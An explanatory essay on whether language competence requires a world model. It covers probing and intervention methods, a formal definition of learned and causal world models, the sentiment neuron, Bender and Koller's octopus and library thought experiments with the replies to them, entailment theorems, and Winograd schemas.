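# Can language competence exist without a model of the world?

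## What counts as language competence and as a model of the world

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models and write fluently about cities, illnesses, court cases and people, though most of what they can do comes from training on text. Researchers disagree about whether this fluency comes from some internal picture of the things a model writes about or only from a very detailed record of how words tend to follow one another. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reports a 2022 survey of researchers who study how computers handle human language. They split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense".

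This disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words. "Language competence" can mean writing grammatical sentences, or writing sentences that are also true and relevant. "World model" can mean anything from an internal record of how things stand to a working simulation. Someone who takes competence to mean grammar and a world model to mean a simulation will find it obvious that a system can have the first without the second. The same claim will seem close to a contradiction to someone who thinks competence requires truth and relevance and who counts any internal record as a world model.

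### How a language model works

Engineers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. They cut a huge collection of text, mostly from the web, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives a stretch of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) explains that the training program then compares the prediction with the actual next token and sends the error back through the network, adjusting the parameters slightly to make the right token more probable. This procedure, called next-token prediction, doesn't take truth into account, so a false sentence on a web page is as good a target as a true one. Developers usually then train the model further, for instance on human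 ratings of its answers.

The network turns input text into probabilities by computing many intermediate numbers, called activations. *Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024), a summer school lecture, describes the usual design. The network assigns each token a long list of numbers. Each layer recomputes these lists, mixing in information from other tokens, and the last token's list in the final layer yields the prediction. The network's parameters stay fixed after training, but its activations depend on the input, so any representation of the particular story it is processing must be in the activations.

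### Grammar and the use of language

Most writers of standard English put "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", not "The dogs in my bedroom is asleep". A program that only counted which words appear side by side would lean towards "is", because the nearest noun, "bedroom", is singular. To choose "are", a system has to connect the verb with "dogs", but it does not have to know anything about dogs, since the same rule works in nonsense sentences. Mahowald and colleagues, who use this example, call this ability formal linguistic competence, meaning knowledge of the rules and statistical regularities of a language. A plainer name for it is "grammatical competence".

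They set it apart from functional competence, the ability to use language in real situations. A pair of sentences from Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, shows the difference. The context is "The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left." Two continuations follow: "The piano is right of Ali" and "The piano is left of Ali". Both are faultless English and only the one with "right" fits. If Ali turns right instead, the answer flips. Writing $C_1$ and $C_2$ for the contexts with the left and the right turn, and $T_1$ and $T_2$ for the continuations with "right" and "left", a competent model should satisfy

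$$P(T_1 \mid C_1) > P(T_1 \mid C_2) \quad\text{and}\quad P(T_2 \mid C_1) < P(T_2 \mid C_2).$$

Each continuation is right in one context and wrong in the other, so a model cannot pass by assigning one of them a higher probability regardless of context.

Mahowald and colleagues count four different things as functional competence: formal reasoning, knowledge of facts and common sense, keeping track of a situation as a text unfolds, and social reasoning. Part of word meaning, such as which words can fill which slot in a sentence, belongs to grammatical competence, and part, such as what pumpkins are like, belongs to functional competence. The distinction between the two competences comes from neuroscience, which finds that they depend on different brain networks.

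The question of world models matters little for grammatical competence alone, since subject–verb agreement plainly does not require a representation of the room a sentence describes. The question about the piano is harder. A person answers it by picturing the scene, but a program could also answer from a stored rule that whatever is in front of someone who turns left ends up on their right. Whether such a rule is a small model of the world or a substitute for one depends on how "a model of the world" is defined.

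### From a lookup table to a simulation

The crudest way to write a program that turns a sequence of tic-tac-toe moves into the resulting board is to use a lookup table that lists every legal sequence with its board. This is feasible because tic-tac-toe has just under 550,000 such sequences, including those of unfinished games. The program never makes a mistake. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use a table of this kind as an example in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. They think it is unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game, and few people would disagree.

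Suppose X takes the centre, O the top left corner and X the bottom right corner. X could reach the same board by taking the bottom right corner first and the centre later. The table stores these as two unrelated lines, and someone could corrupt one without affecting the other. The game has only 5,478 distinct positions, so the table stores each one about a hundred times on average.

A program with a state model instead keeps nine values, one for each square, each of them empty, X or O. Both orders of play lead to the same nine values, and the program uses these values for whatever it does next, such as listing the free squares. A dynamics model is the rule that takes a position and a move and gives the next position. In this game, the chosen square receives the player's mark and the other eight stay the same. With that rule, a program can look ahead by working out the results of moves that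 nobody has made, which it can't do with only a record of the current position. Here "world model" covers both state models and dynamics models, and the narrower term appears where the difference matters.

All of these programs would give identical answers about ordinary games, but unusual cases or an inspection of their internal workings would reveal differences. Language is far too varied for a complete table, so nobody seriously proposes that a language model is one. The realistic alternative to a world model is a large stock of rules of thumb, each of which works only for some inputs. A network could also combine a world model with rules of thumb, and Li and colleagues think it possible that many do.

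Andreas treats being a model as a matter of degree and illustrates this with the solar system. A printed chart of the planets shows how much farther Saturn is from the sun than Mercury is. An orrery, a clockwork model with a crank, also shows when the planets will next line up. Working out what would happen if Mars had never existed takes a full physical simulation. Andreas placed the language models of 2024 somewhere between the chart and the orrery. Mitchell adds that a chart or an orrery is useful only when somebody reads it, and that it is unclear what does the reading inside a brain or a neural network. A network could contain the equivalent of a good map that no other part of the network uses.

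### Probes and interventions

Researchers look for such maps with probes, which are small functions trained to predict some fact about the world from a network's activations. To build a probe for a board game, a researcher runs the network on many games for which the true board is known, records the activations, and trains the probe to predict what is on a given square from the activations alone. The researcher then tests it on new games. A linear probe, the usual choice, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results.

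Researchers keep the probe this weak because a powerful one could do the work they are trying to find in the network. If a network only copied the list of moves in a chess game into its activations, a powerful probe could learn the rules of chess and reconstruct the board from the list, and the researcher would wrongly credit the network. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes a check that John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised. They gave the probe a second task with random labels, which it could solve only by memorizing, and measured how much better it did on the real task. The gap tended to be large for linear probes and small for more complex ones, which suggests that the complex probes owed some of their accuracy to memorization. Probes can also recover a good deal of information from networks whose parameters are random, so a probe's accuracy means little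 without a baseline.

Even a linear probe that passes these checks shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for interpreting neural networks, gives the example of "leftover" information from an earlier stage of processing that no later stage uses. In an experiment Belinkov cites, he, Abhilasha Ravichander and Eduard Hovy trained networks on data in which some linguistic property had the same value in every example, making it useless for the task. Probes could still learn to detect it from the networks' activations.

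An intervention goes further than a probe by testing whether the network uses the information the probe found. The researcher edits the activations that seem to encode the board so that they encode a different one, with an O where there was an X, and lets the computation continue. If the network's predictions change as the altered board would require, the network was using that information. A failed intervention is harder to interpret because, as Li and colleagues point out, a network may write and read the same information at several layers, so an edit to one layer can leave the original in place elsewhere.

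### A definition that experiments can check

Li and colleagues build their definition out of these methods, in the hope of turning heated arguments about world models into questions that an experiment could answer. Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world $W$ is a real living room. An observation function $\alpha$, here the robot's camera, turns the room into input data. The network that steers the robot falls into two halves at some chosen layer: $f_1$ computes the activations at that layer from the input, and $f_2$ computes the output from those activations. Two more functions lead to the candidate model $M$, a floor plan with the robot's position marked on it. The modelling function $\varphi_1$ goes directly from the room to the plan, as a person would in drawing it. The readout $g$ goes from the activations to the plan, and is in effect a probe. The network contains the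 world model $M$ if

$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha.$$

We read the right-hand side from right to left. We photograph the room, pass the photograph through the first half of the network, and apply the readout to the activations. The result has to match the plan someone would draw by looking at the room. A good approximation is enough, because real networks are never exact.

As it stands, the equation is too easy to satisfy, because one could choose any readout and then define the modelling function to match its output. Li and colleagues therefore require both $g$ and $\varphi_1$ to belong to classes of simple functions that the researcher fixes in advance. For $g$, these might be linear functions or functions that read a single neuron. Simplicity is harder to define for $\varphi_1$, because the world is rarely a mathematical object. Li and colleagues settle for functions that a person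 can understand and describe, which they admit is vague.

Further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. A model of the tic-tac-toe board can fail this condition. If the input has a separate slot for each combination of turn and square, with a 1 for every move made and a 0 everywhere else, adding up the centre slots for X's turns shows whether X occupies the centre. The same works for every other square, so the whole board is a linear function of the input, and finding it inside a network with a linear probe would not show that the network had learned it. In Othello, later moves flip pieces already on the board, so adding up slots does not give their colours.

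Li and colleagues give less obvious examples. Counts of which words occur near one another already contain rough maps of the real world. Similarly, subtracting one position of a pendulum from the next gives a good estimate of its speed, so finding the speed inside a network that receives a series of positions is not a significant discovery. The mathematician Floris Takens proved more generally that, for a system with $n$ variables, $2n+1$ successive readings of a single quantity are typically enough to reconstruct the full state.

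Li and colleagues reserve the word *emergent* for models of the world that no simple function could recover from the network's output either. If a network's task is to print the board, we would expect to find the board in its activations.

Finally, a world model is *causal* if it makes a difference to what the network does. Let $A$ be some aspect of the output and $h$ the function that extracts it. The model is causal with respect to that aspect if some function $\varphi_2$ from $M$ to $A$ satisfies

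$$h \circ f_2 = \varphi_2 \circ g,$$

so that knowing the state of the model is enough to predict that aspect of the output. The aspect has to vary, or the equation would hold for trivial reasons. Interventions are the natural test. A stronger version would have the model determine the entire output, which Li and colleagues think unlikely for anything inside ChatGPT. For general-purpose systems they expect at most *local* world models, which explain the network's behaviour on some range of inputs and may have no role outside it.

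### The sentiment neuron

Their worked example comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017), which trained a network with 4,096 units on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network was trained only to predict the next byte, which in English text is roughly the next character, with no labels showing which reviews were favourable. When the researchers then trained a linear classifier to sort reviews by sentiment from the network's activations, they found that it relied almost entirely on one unit. A simple threshold on that unit correctly classified 92.30% of film reviews from IMDB, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units.

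| Symbol | Role in the definition | Sentiment neuron |
|---|---|---|
| $W$ | world | reviewers, with their opinions and feelings |
| $\alpha$ | observation function | writing and collecting the reviews |
| $f_1$ | first half of the network | the computation from text to activations |
| $g$ | readout | reading the value of one unit |
| $M$ | world model | how favourable the writer feels |
| $\varphi_1$ | modelling function | a person judging the sentiment |
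| $A$ | aspect of the output | sentiment of the text the network generates |

The readout is about as simple as possible, and people judge sentiment quickly, so both functions qualify. When Radford and colleagues held the unit at 1 while the network generated text, it produced reviews such as "Best hammock ever!" When they held it at −1, the network produced complaints about broken products, with some cheerful sentences mixed in. The model therefore has a causal effect on sentiment. It falls far short of determining the output, because knowing that a reviewer is annoyed is not enough to predict the next letter.

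Whether the model counts as learned is less clear, because the answer depends on what a researcher treats as the input and which functions of it they call simple. In the same comparison on IMDB reviews, an older linear classifier that used sequences of up to three words, with no neural network, scored 91.87%. If the input is word sequences, then, a simple function of it predicts sentiment well. But the network received single characters, and a weighted sum of characters would reveal very little about sentiment.

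Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, questioned the neuron's importance. Removing it from the classifier's inputs lowered accuracy on IMDB only from 92.28% to 91.77%, and on another set of film reviews 100 units picked at random usually beat it. The network therefore holds a good deal of information about sentiment in other units. This result doesn't undermine the intervention of Radford and colleagues, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier's inputs and not from the language model. Another of their tests poses a greater problem for the idea that the activations model the writer's state of mind. Appending the word "Wonderful" to short film reviews cut the accuracy of a classifier using all the units from about 92% to 52%. A human reader would not change their mind so easily about what the reviewer thought. The activations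 at the end of a text seem to reflect partly the tone of the last few words.

### Other meanings of "world model"

The sentiment neuron is a minimal state model. Li and colleagues deliberately leave aside the effects of actions, so a network can meet their definition without being able to work out what would happen next. Much of AI research uses "world model" to mean that ability. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, the term still has no generally accepted definition. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, it usually means a learned model of how a situation changes, together with a prediction of reward, which a program can use for planning. Developers of video generators also use it for systems that produce realistic footage but don't model actions. In both cases the world model is the whole predictive system, whereas for Li and colleagues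 it is something that may or may not exist inside one. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires a world model to handle data from all the senses, which would exclude any text-only system regardless of what is inside it.

The definition also excludes purely behavioural tests. The piano question, for example, shows whether a model answers correctly but not how it reaches its answer. Li and colleagues exclude these tests because of cases like the tic-tac-toe table, and because people usually want to know whether good performance will carry over to unfamiliar inputs. The definition is not an account of understanding either. *Beyond World Models* (2025) uses cases from philosophy to argue that even a system with both states and transitions could lack something that human understanding involves.

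Three views of the main question draw on these distinctions. The first is that fluent text needs no model of the world, because patterns among words are enough to produce it. The second is that predicting text well enough requires such a model, because what people write depends on what the world is like. The third, which Mahowald and colleagues defend, is that grammar and knowledge of the world are separate abilities, so a system can master grammar while its knowledge of the world stays patchy.

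## The case that fluent text needs no model of the world

The best-known argument for the first view is about meaning. When the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) in 2020, researchers and journalists were crediting new language models, such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2, with understanding what they read. Bender and Koller thought this was a confusion. They argued that a system that has learned only from text cannot have learned what the text means, and that fluent output is no evidence that it has.

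### Meaning as a link to something outside language

By *form* Bender and Koller mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or the bytes of a file. People produce forms for a purpose, for instance to inform somebody, to ask for something or just to be sociable. Bender and Koller call this purpose a communicative intent. If $E$ is the set of expressions in a language and $I$ the set of communicative intents, meaning is a relation

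$$M \subseteq E \times I,$$

which contains every pair $(e, i)$ such that a speaker can use the expression $e$ to convey the intent $i$. To understand $e$ is to work out $i$.

A second relation, $C$, assigns each expression its conventional meanings, which stay the same in every context. Conventional meaning rarely settles the speaker's intent by itself. If someone says that a photographer asked them to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to guess, from what they know about portraits, that this meant putting a hand inside their coat. Conventional meanings also connect language to something outside it, because a sentence's conventional meaning must at least provide a way to check whether the sentence is true of some world. That world can be a bank account or something the speaker made up.

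The argument then runs as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something that is not language.
2. The training data of a language model contain only expressions.
3. No learner can work out a relation from data that show only one side of it.
4. So training on text alone cannot teach a system meaning.

If the third premise is right, a cleverer learner would not help, and neither would more text, which adds only to the side that the learner already has. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had made a similar point in 1990, when he described the symbol grounding problem. He argued that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, since every definition leads only to more Chinese. The dictionary lacks *grounding*, the connection between words and the things they stand for.

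Bender and Koller illustrate the premise with two deliberately unfair tests. In the first, a language model is trained on all the correct Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub, but is never shown what a program does when it runs. It is then asked to run one. In the second, a model is trained on English text and, separately, on photographs without captions, then asked how many dogs in a new photograph are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that the training never covered these tasks, but reply that someone who knows a language can do such things, so the training has left out part of the language.

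Bender and Koller allow that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with pictures, or from test questions with labelled answers. Developers now train most chatbots on images and human ratings as well as text, so Bender and Koller's argument strictly applies only to the text-prediction part of that training.

### The octopus test

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph over an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see either island, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies very accurately. O then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

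At first A notices nothing, because she and B have mostly exchanged small talk to pass the evenings, and in small talk a reply only has to be coherent. Bender and Koller thus concede from the start that pattern matching is enough for much ordinary conversation.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions for building one, and asks how it went and what could be better. O doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but it has noticed that these words occur in much the same contexts as "mango" and "nail", and that B tended to answer messages about such things with praise. So it replies "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied, because she assumes that whoever writes English has something to say, and she supplies the meaning herself.

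Finally, a bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and begs B to tell her how to make a weapon. Vague praise would not help her. To give a useful answer, O would have to connect "bear" and "stick" with real things and reason about what a person could do with them. Bender and Koller say that O would fail, and that A, if she survived, would find out she had been talking to an impostor.

### Parrots and a library

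The idea's catchphrase, "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance), comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* dealt mainly with problems with large language models, such as their energy use and biases, but it also described a language model as a system that stitches pieces of text together according to how likely they are to combine, without any reference to meaning. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021) granted in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* that the best models of that year still lapsed into parrot-like incoherence, but they knew of no definitive reason why later models could not come to understand language.

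Bender published a second thought experiment in May 2023, when ChatGPT was already in wide use. You are in the National Library of Thailand and know no Thai. You have unlimited time and all the Thai books you want, except those with pictures or any writing in another language, and you have nobody to ask. You could learn which strings are common and which tend to follow which, but Bender argues that you would never work out from this what the books are about. In Bender's view, people who expect to manage it are usually counting on outside help, such as an illustrated encyclopaedia. The web developer Bjarnason (2023) quotes the essay's conclusion about language models in a note of the same name, *Thought experiment in the National Library of Thailand*: "The only knowledge it has is knowledge of distribution of linguistic form."

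### Meaning as a word's role among other words

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the first premise because many words have meaning without standing for any object. "Justice" is one, and "perpetual motion machine" is another, since no such machine could exist. Even when a word does refer to objects, they don't settle its meaning. We would accept a piece of clear glass, or a radio tag inside the envelope, as a postage stamp if somebody paid for it and it got the letter delivered. According to conceptual role theory, which Piantadosi and Hill favour, the concept of a stamp is defined by its connections with paying, letters and delivery. On this view, a system has at least part of that concept if its internal states stand in the right relations to one another, whatever data it learned from.

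Bender and Koller anticipated something like this. They accept that a model can learn from text how similar two words are, but they call similarity a weak reflection of meaning. They say that an account of meaning limited to language leaves out what language is for.

Piantadosi and Hill agree with the other side that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what coconuts look like. They compare the octopus to people who talked about water before anyone knew its chemical composition, and whose concept of water was incomplete but not empty. To that extent, the dispute is about how to use the word "meaning".

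The disagreement is also one of substance. Bender and Koller describe the messages on the cable as a projection of A's and B's intents, and they think it hopeless to reconstruct the intents from the messages. Piantadosi and Hill also think of text as a projection, in their case of human thought, but they point out that projections can sometimes be undone, as in theorems like Takens's on recovering a system's full state. This is only an analogy, since nobody has shown that text meets the conditions of such a theorem. But they also cite evidence that a model trained on text alone had recovered much of the geometry of colours (which colours lie close to which). Other researchers they cite had matched up the word representations of two languages without a dictionary, well enough to translate between them.

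That second finding suggests that a visitor to the library with a computer and a large collection of English text might work out what Thai words mean by matching patterns in the Thai books to patterns in English. The visitor would be relying on English they already understood, so Bender could still argue that nobody can learn a *first* language this way. But the matching works only because the two bodies of text share a structure, and the obvious explanation is that Thai and English writers live in the same world.

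### What speakers leave behind in their text

Other researchers have used mathematics to challenge the third premise. People mostly try to say true things and avoid repeating them, so the facts affect what they write, and a learner might be able to infer those facts from the text. Programmers, for example, often include tests, such as a line asserting that `x` equals 3 after the program has set it to 3. They want their tests to pass, so these lines reveal something about what the code does. Bender and Koller reply that a learner could use the tests only if its developers had equipped it to recognize and interpret them, which would already be partial grounding.

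Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how much a perfect learner could learn from such assertions. Their learner can find out whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. It succeeds if its representations of the expressions are enough on their own to determine which expressions are equal in which contexts.

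Their first theorem covers languages in which an expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in simple arithmetic. The learner always succeeds on these languages. Given "2+2", it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, queries whether each one equals "2+2", and represents the expression by the position of the first match. "4" gets the same number, and expressions with other values get different ones.

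The second theorem shows that this can fail when values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of small programming languages, each with its own hidden number $m$, which may be infinite. The function `leq()` checks whether a visible number $n$ is less than $m$, and the learner has to work out when `leq()` has the same value as `True`. If $m$ is infinite, it always does. But the learner can ask only finitely many questions. Let $n_q$ be the largest $n$ it asks about. In the language with $m = n_q + 1$, it would get the same answers and form the same representations, but `leq()` would be false for every $n$ above $n_q$. So the learner must be wrong about at least one of the two languages.

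Merrill and colleagues think this strengthens Bender and Koller's case, although they say they have proved nothing about natural languages. It strengthens the case less than it seems to, because a learner that could run the programs, but not look up $m$, would also see results for only finitely many values of $n$ and would fail in the same way. Both learners fail because they have finite evidence about infinitely many cases, as does anyone who learns from experience. The standard is also severe, because one wrong answer counts as failure. If $n$ has an upper limit, the learner can find everything it needs by repeatedly halving the range.

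A year later Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved something more favourable to language models. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is. "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat". Take an artificial speaker who chooses at random among the sentences they believe to be true, and let $p(xy)$ be the probability that a text begins with sentence $x$ followed by sentence $y$. Then

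$$x \text{ entails } y \iff p(xy) = p(xx).$$

A speaker who says that John has at least two cats must also believe that he has at least one, so "at least one" is exactly as likely to come next as a repetition of "at least two". After "at least one", however, "at least two" is less likely than a repetition, because some speakers believe that John has exactly one cat. They might repeat themselves, but they would never go on to say "at least two". A model that had learned these probabilities perfectly would therefore contain the information about which sentences follow from which, even though it had been trained only on sentences.

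Nobody talks like this speaker, so Merrill and colleagues prove a similar theorem for speakers who weigh how informative a sentence is against the effort of saying it, a picture of conversation that goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice. With $\square$ for the end of a text, the condition becomes

$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\square)} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\square)},$$

which means, roughly, that adding $y$ after $x$ is as pointless as saying $y$ twice. To estimate these probabilities by counting, one would need about $10^{10}$ sentences if the sentences have four words, which is about the size of the training data of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. For ten-word sentences one would need ten million times as many.

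A language model does not have to count, because it can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen. In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on models from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using standard collections of sentence pairs. The test identified entailed sentences well above chance, and it generally worked better with models that were better at predicting text. But entailed sentences tended to be more likely continuations, whereas the theory predicted they would be less likely. Merrill and colleagues suspect this is because people repeat themselves far more than the theory's ideal speaker would, for instance when they explain something. In a search of books, news, reviews and other web text, at least one sentence in a thousand was entailed by the five before it, while the theory predicted at most about one in a hundred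 thousand. The theorem's assumptions about speakers were wrong, but the results support its main idea that logical relations leave traces in text which models can pick up.

Bender and Koller could accept all of this, because entailment is a relation between sentences. A learner might know that "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat" and still have no idea what a cat is.

### Words with a history

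Perhaps a model does not have to learn what its words stand for. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine ants whose trail in the sand happens to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a student who has read a single, mistaken sentence about Giuseppe Peano, texts you the same words. The ants have not said anything, but Luke has said something false about Peano, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved it. Although Luke's only real belief about Peano is true of Gödel, he still refers to Peano because he got the name from people who got it from other people, in a chain that leads back to Peano. Similarly, someone who can't tell elms from beeches can point at an elm, call it a beech and be wrong.

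This view of reference, called externalism, comes from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. The words in a model's training data have histories of this kind. If the model counts as a member of the community that uses them, its "Peano" refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen think a fluent chatbot looks more like Luke than like the ants, but do not claim to have settled the question. They also note that Bender and Koller's main claim is a different one, about what a model can learn.

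Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that words need a speaker's intentions to have meaning. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window", but it turns out to be a cricket bat. Most people would say she was wrong, even if everyone present took her to mean the cricket bat, so her intention must help determine what she said. Intentions also determine which conventions apply, such as whether "boot" can mean part of a car, as in Britain, or only footwear, as in Canada. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a language model's sentences mean nothing, however useful they are, because in their view the model has no such intentions.

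Piantadosi and Hill would deny the point about intentions. They argue that a model's words have an intended meaning because they come from internal states with conceptual roles. The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick holds that researchers should settle such questions by studying the representations inside models, not by thought experiment alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) counts her argument among the main replies to the sceptics.

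### What became of the bear

Bender and Koller did run one experiment, in which they gave GPT-2 a version of A's plea. The output included "Take one stick and punch the bear", followed by an instruction to run to the store. They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" five times. Four completions gave seven, six, ten and five, and the other gave no number. They wrote that this sum was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM".

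The second half of that prediction failed almost immediately. In OpenAI's 2020 tests, GPT-3, also trained only to predict text, added two-digit numbers nearly without error when the prompt included worked examples. Today's chatbots can do such sums and give sensible advice about bears, though they have learned from more than text.

The verdict from the library shows that Bender did not change her mind. She and Koller had explained in 2020 why good answers would not impress her. Readers supply the meaning, as A did with the catapult. Models also rely on accidental patterns in tests. BERT did well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but its score fell to chance when other researchers added negated versions of the items. A system could also score well by storing a great many responses, although Bender and Koller thought that people have too many new things to say for this ever to amount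 to human-like understanding. They wrote that if translation without a dictionary became as accurate as ordinary machine translation, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they said one could also infer that accurate translation does not require understanding.

Each of these answers is reasonable about a single success, but together they undermine the octopus story. Bender and Koller said that a sufficiently sensitive test would expose any system trained only on form, and they gave the bear as an example of such a test. Bad advice about the bear can support their claim only if good advice would have counted against it. O also had less to learn from than any language model, because it had read only two people's small talk. A collection of text as large as the web includes guides to surviving bear attacks. An octopus that had studied them might save A's life without ever having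 seen a stick, because the guides relate bears, sticks and people in ways that match how these things behave.

### Structure without reference

Suppose A's and B's messages mention over the years that the spring is a short walk north of the hut, that the beach is west of the spring, and so on. O could work out an arrangement of these places and use it to predict how far the beach is from the hut, without knowing what a beach is. If a simple readout could recover that map from O's internal states, O would have a state model of the island by the definition of Li and colleagues. The researcher applying the readout, not O, would have to connect the map with the island. Sceptics would object to this. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains their view that representations without grounding have meaning only for an outside interpreter. But O would still have the map and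 could still use it, so O could hold a structure that mirrors the world even if its words do not refer.

The converse inference fails too. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though Luke knows almost nothing about him and has only one substantive belief about him, which is false.

Bender and Koller's conclusion about meaning is therefore compatible with language models containing models of the world. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's position is too, and they accept that people can gain knowledge from a language model's output. The prediction about the bear does assume that O lacks a model of the world, because O is bound to fail only if nothing inside it corresponds to how bears and sticks behave. The popular use of "stochastic parrot" for a system that contains nothing but statistics about words makes the same assumption about language models.

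### LeCun and Barenholtz

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has an objection to language models that concerns structure. By a world model he means chiefly a dynamics model that a machine can use for planning. In *LLMs show that perception doesn't reveal reality*, the computational psychologist Barenholtz summed up LeCun's position in December 2026 as the view that a machine needs a real model of the world to be truly intelligent, and that language models lack one. LeCun could be right even if language models' words refer and the models represent the current state of the world well. O might have an excellent map of the island but be unable to work out what would happen if A dammed the spring. LeCun does not deny that language models write well, so if he is right, a system can write fluently without a usable dynamics model, though it might still need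 a state model.

Barenholtz goes much further and argues that a language model stores no facts and no model of the world. It writes a word, feeds it back in and produces the next. Barenholtz thinks brains work in a similar way. On this account, how far away a door looks is a cue for how to move to get through it, not part of an inner picture. The main argument is that the brain doesn't need such a picture, and Barenholtz quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks: "the world is its own best model". The brain's job is to produce useful behaviour, and if the senses deliver enough information to reconstruct a scene, the brain might as well act on that information directly.

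Brooks's advice suits a robot, which can look again whenever it needs to know where something is. A language model can only go back to the text. That may be enough for anything the text states outright, but no sentence about Ali and the piano gives the piano's position after Ali turns, so something in the model's computation has to supply it. An internal stand-in for the world may also save computation when a system has to answer many questions about one situation. The system can work out the situation once and read the answers off, as a tic-tac-toe program does by storing nine values, one for each square.

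Some of the disagreement comes from the word "stores". A network that recomputes the board position from the list of moves for each prediction stores no board between predictions. It would still have a state model by Li and colleagues' definition, which is based on activations. Barenholtz mentions that researchers have decoded the locations of cities and the state of an Othello board from networks' activations, and that this has persuaded many of them that these systems build models of the world. Such experiments could refute Barenholtz's claim if interventions showed that the networks use the decoded information, but they cannot refute Bender and Koller's claim about meaning.

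## The case that good prediction requires a model of the world

The oldest form of this argument comes from machine translation. In a 1949 memorandum that launched much of the field, Warren Weaver suggested that a program could determine the meaning of an ambiguous word from enough of the surrounding words. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel replied in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) with a sentence he thought no computer would ever get right: "The box was in the pen."

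In a story, a boy looks for his toy box and finds it in the pen. A translator has to decide whether "pen" means a writing pen or a playpen. Readers choose the playpen without noticing the ambiguity. Bar-Hillel thought they could do this because they know roughly how big these things are, and a toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen. Nearby words can mislead a translator. A program that chooses the writing pen whenever "inkstand" is close by will translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but "The inkstand was in the pen" incorrectly.

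When colleagues asked why nobody could give the machine this knowledge, Bar-Hillel replied that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". In a sense, people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People work out such facts when they need them, so no list of stored facts could replace the ability to infer.

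Bar-Hillel was wrong about what computers would be able to do. Today's chatbots translate his sentence correctly, although it is so famous that their training data probably include discussions of it. But he could still be right that the correct translation depends on knowledge of the world.

### Winograd schemas

Half a century later, Hector Levesque turned Bar-Hillel's idea into a test. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, describes it in full. In the best-known item, the sentence is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big," and the question is what is too big. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Every item is a pair of sentences like these, called a Winograd schema after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained an early example. The examiner picks one sentence of each pair at random,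 so a trick that ignores the changed word is right only half the time.

Levesque and colleagues also tried to exclude pairs that a program could solve by word association. In one draft sentence, a racecar zoomed past a school bus because it was "going so fast". They replaced the racecar with a delivery truck because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. They called the resulting pairs "Google-proof", meaning that access to a huge amount of text would not help much. They thought a program could beat guessing only by figuring out what was going on.

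For some years the Winograd Schema Challenge seemed to work as intended. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, report that the best of six programs in a 2016 competition scored 58% on a set of similar pronoun questions. In May 2019 a language model reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences, and in November another reached 90.1%, compared with about 95% for people.

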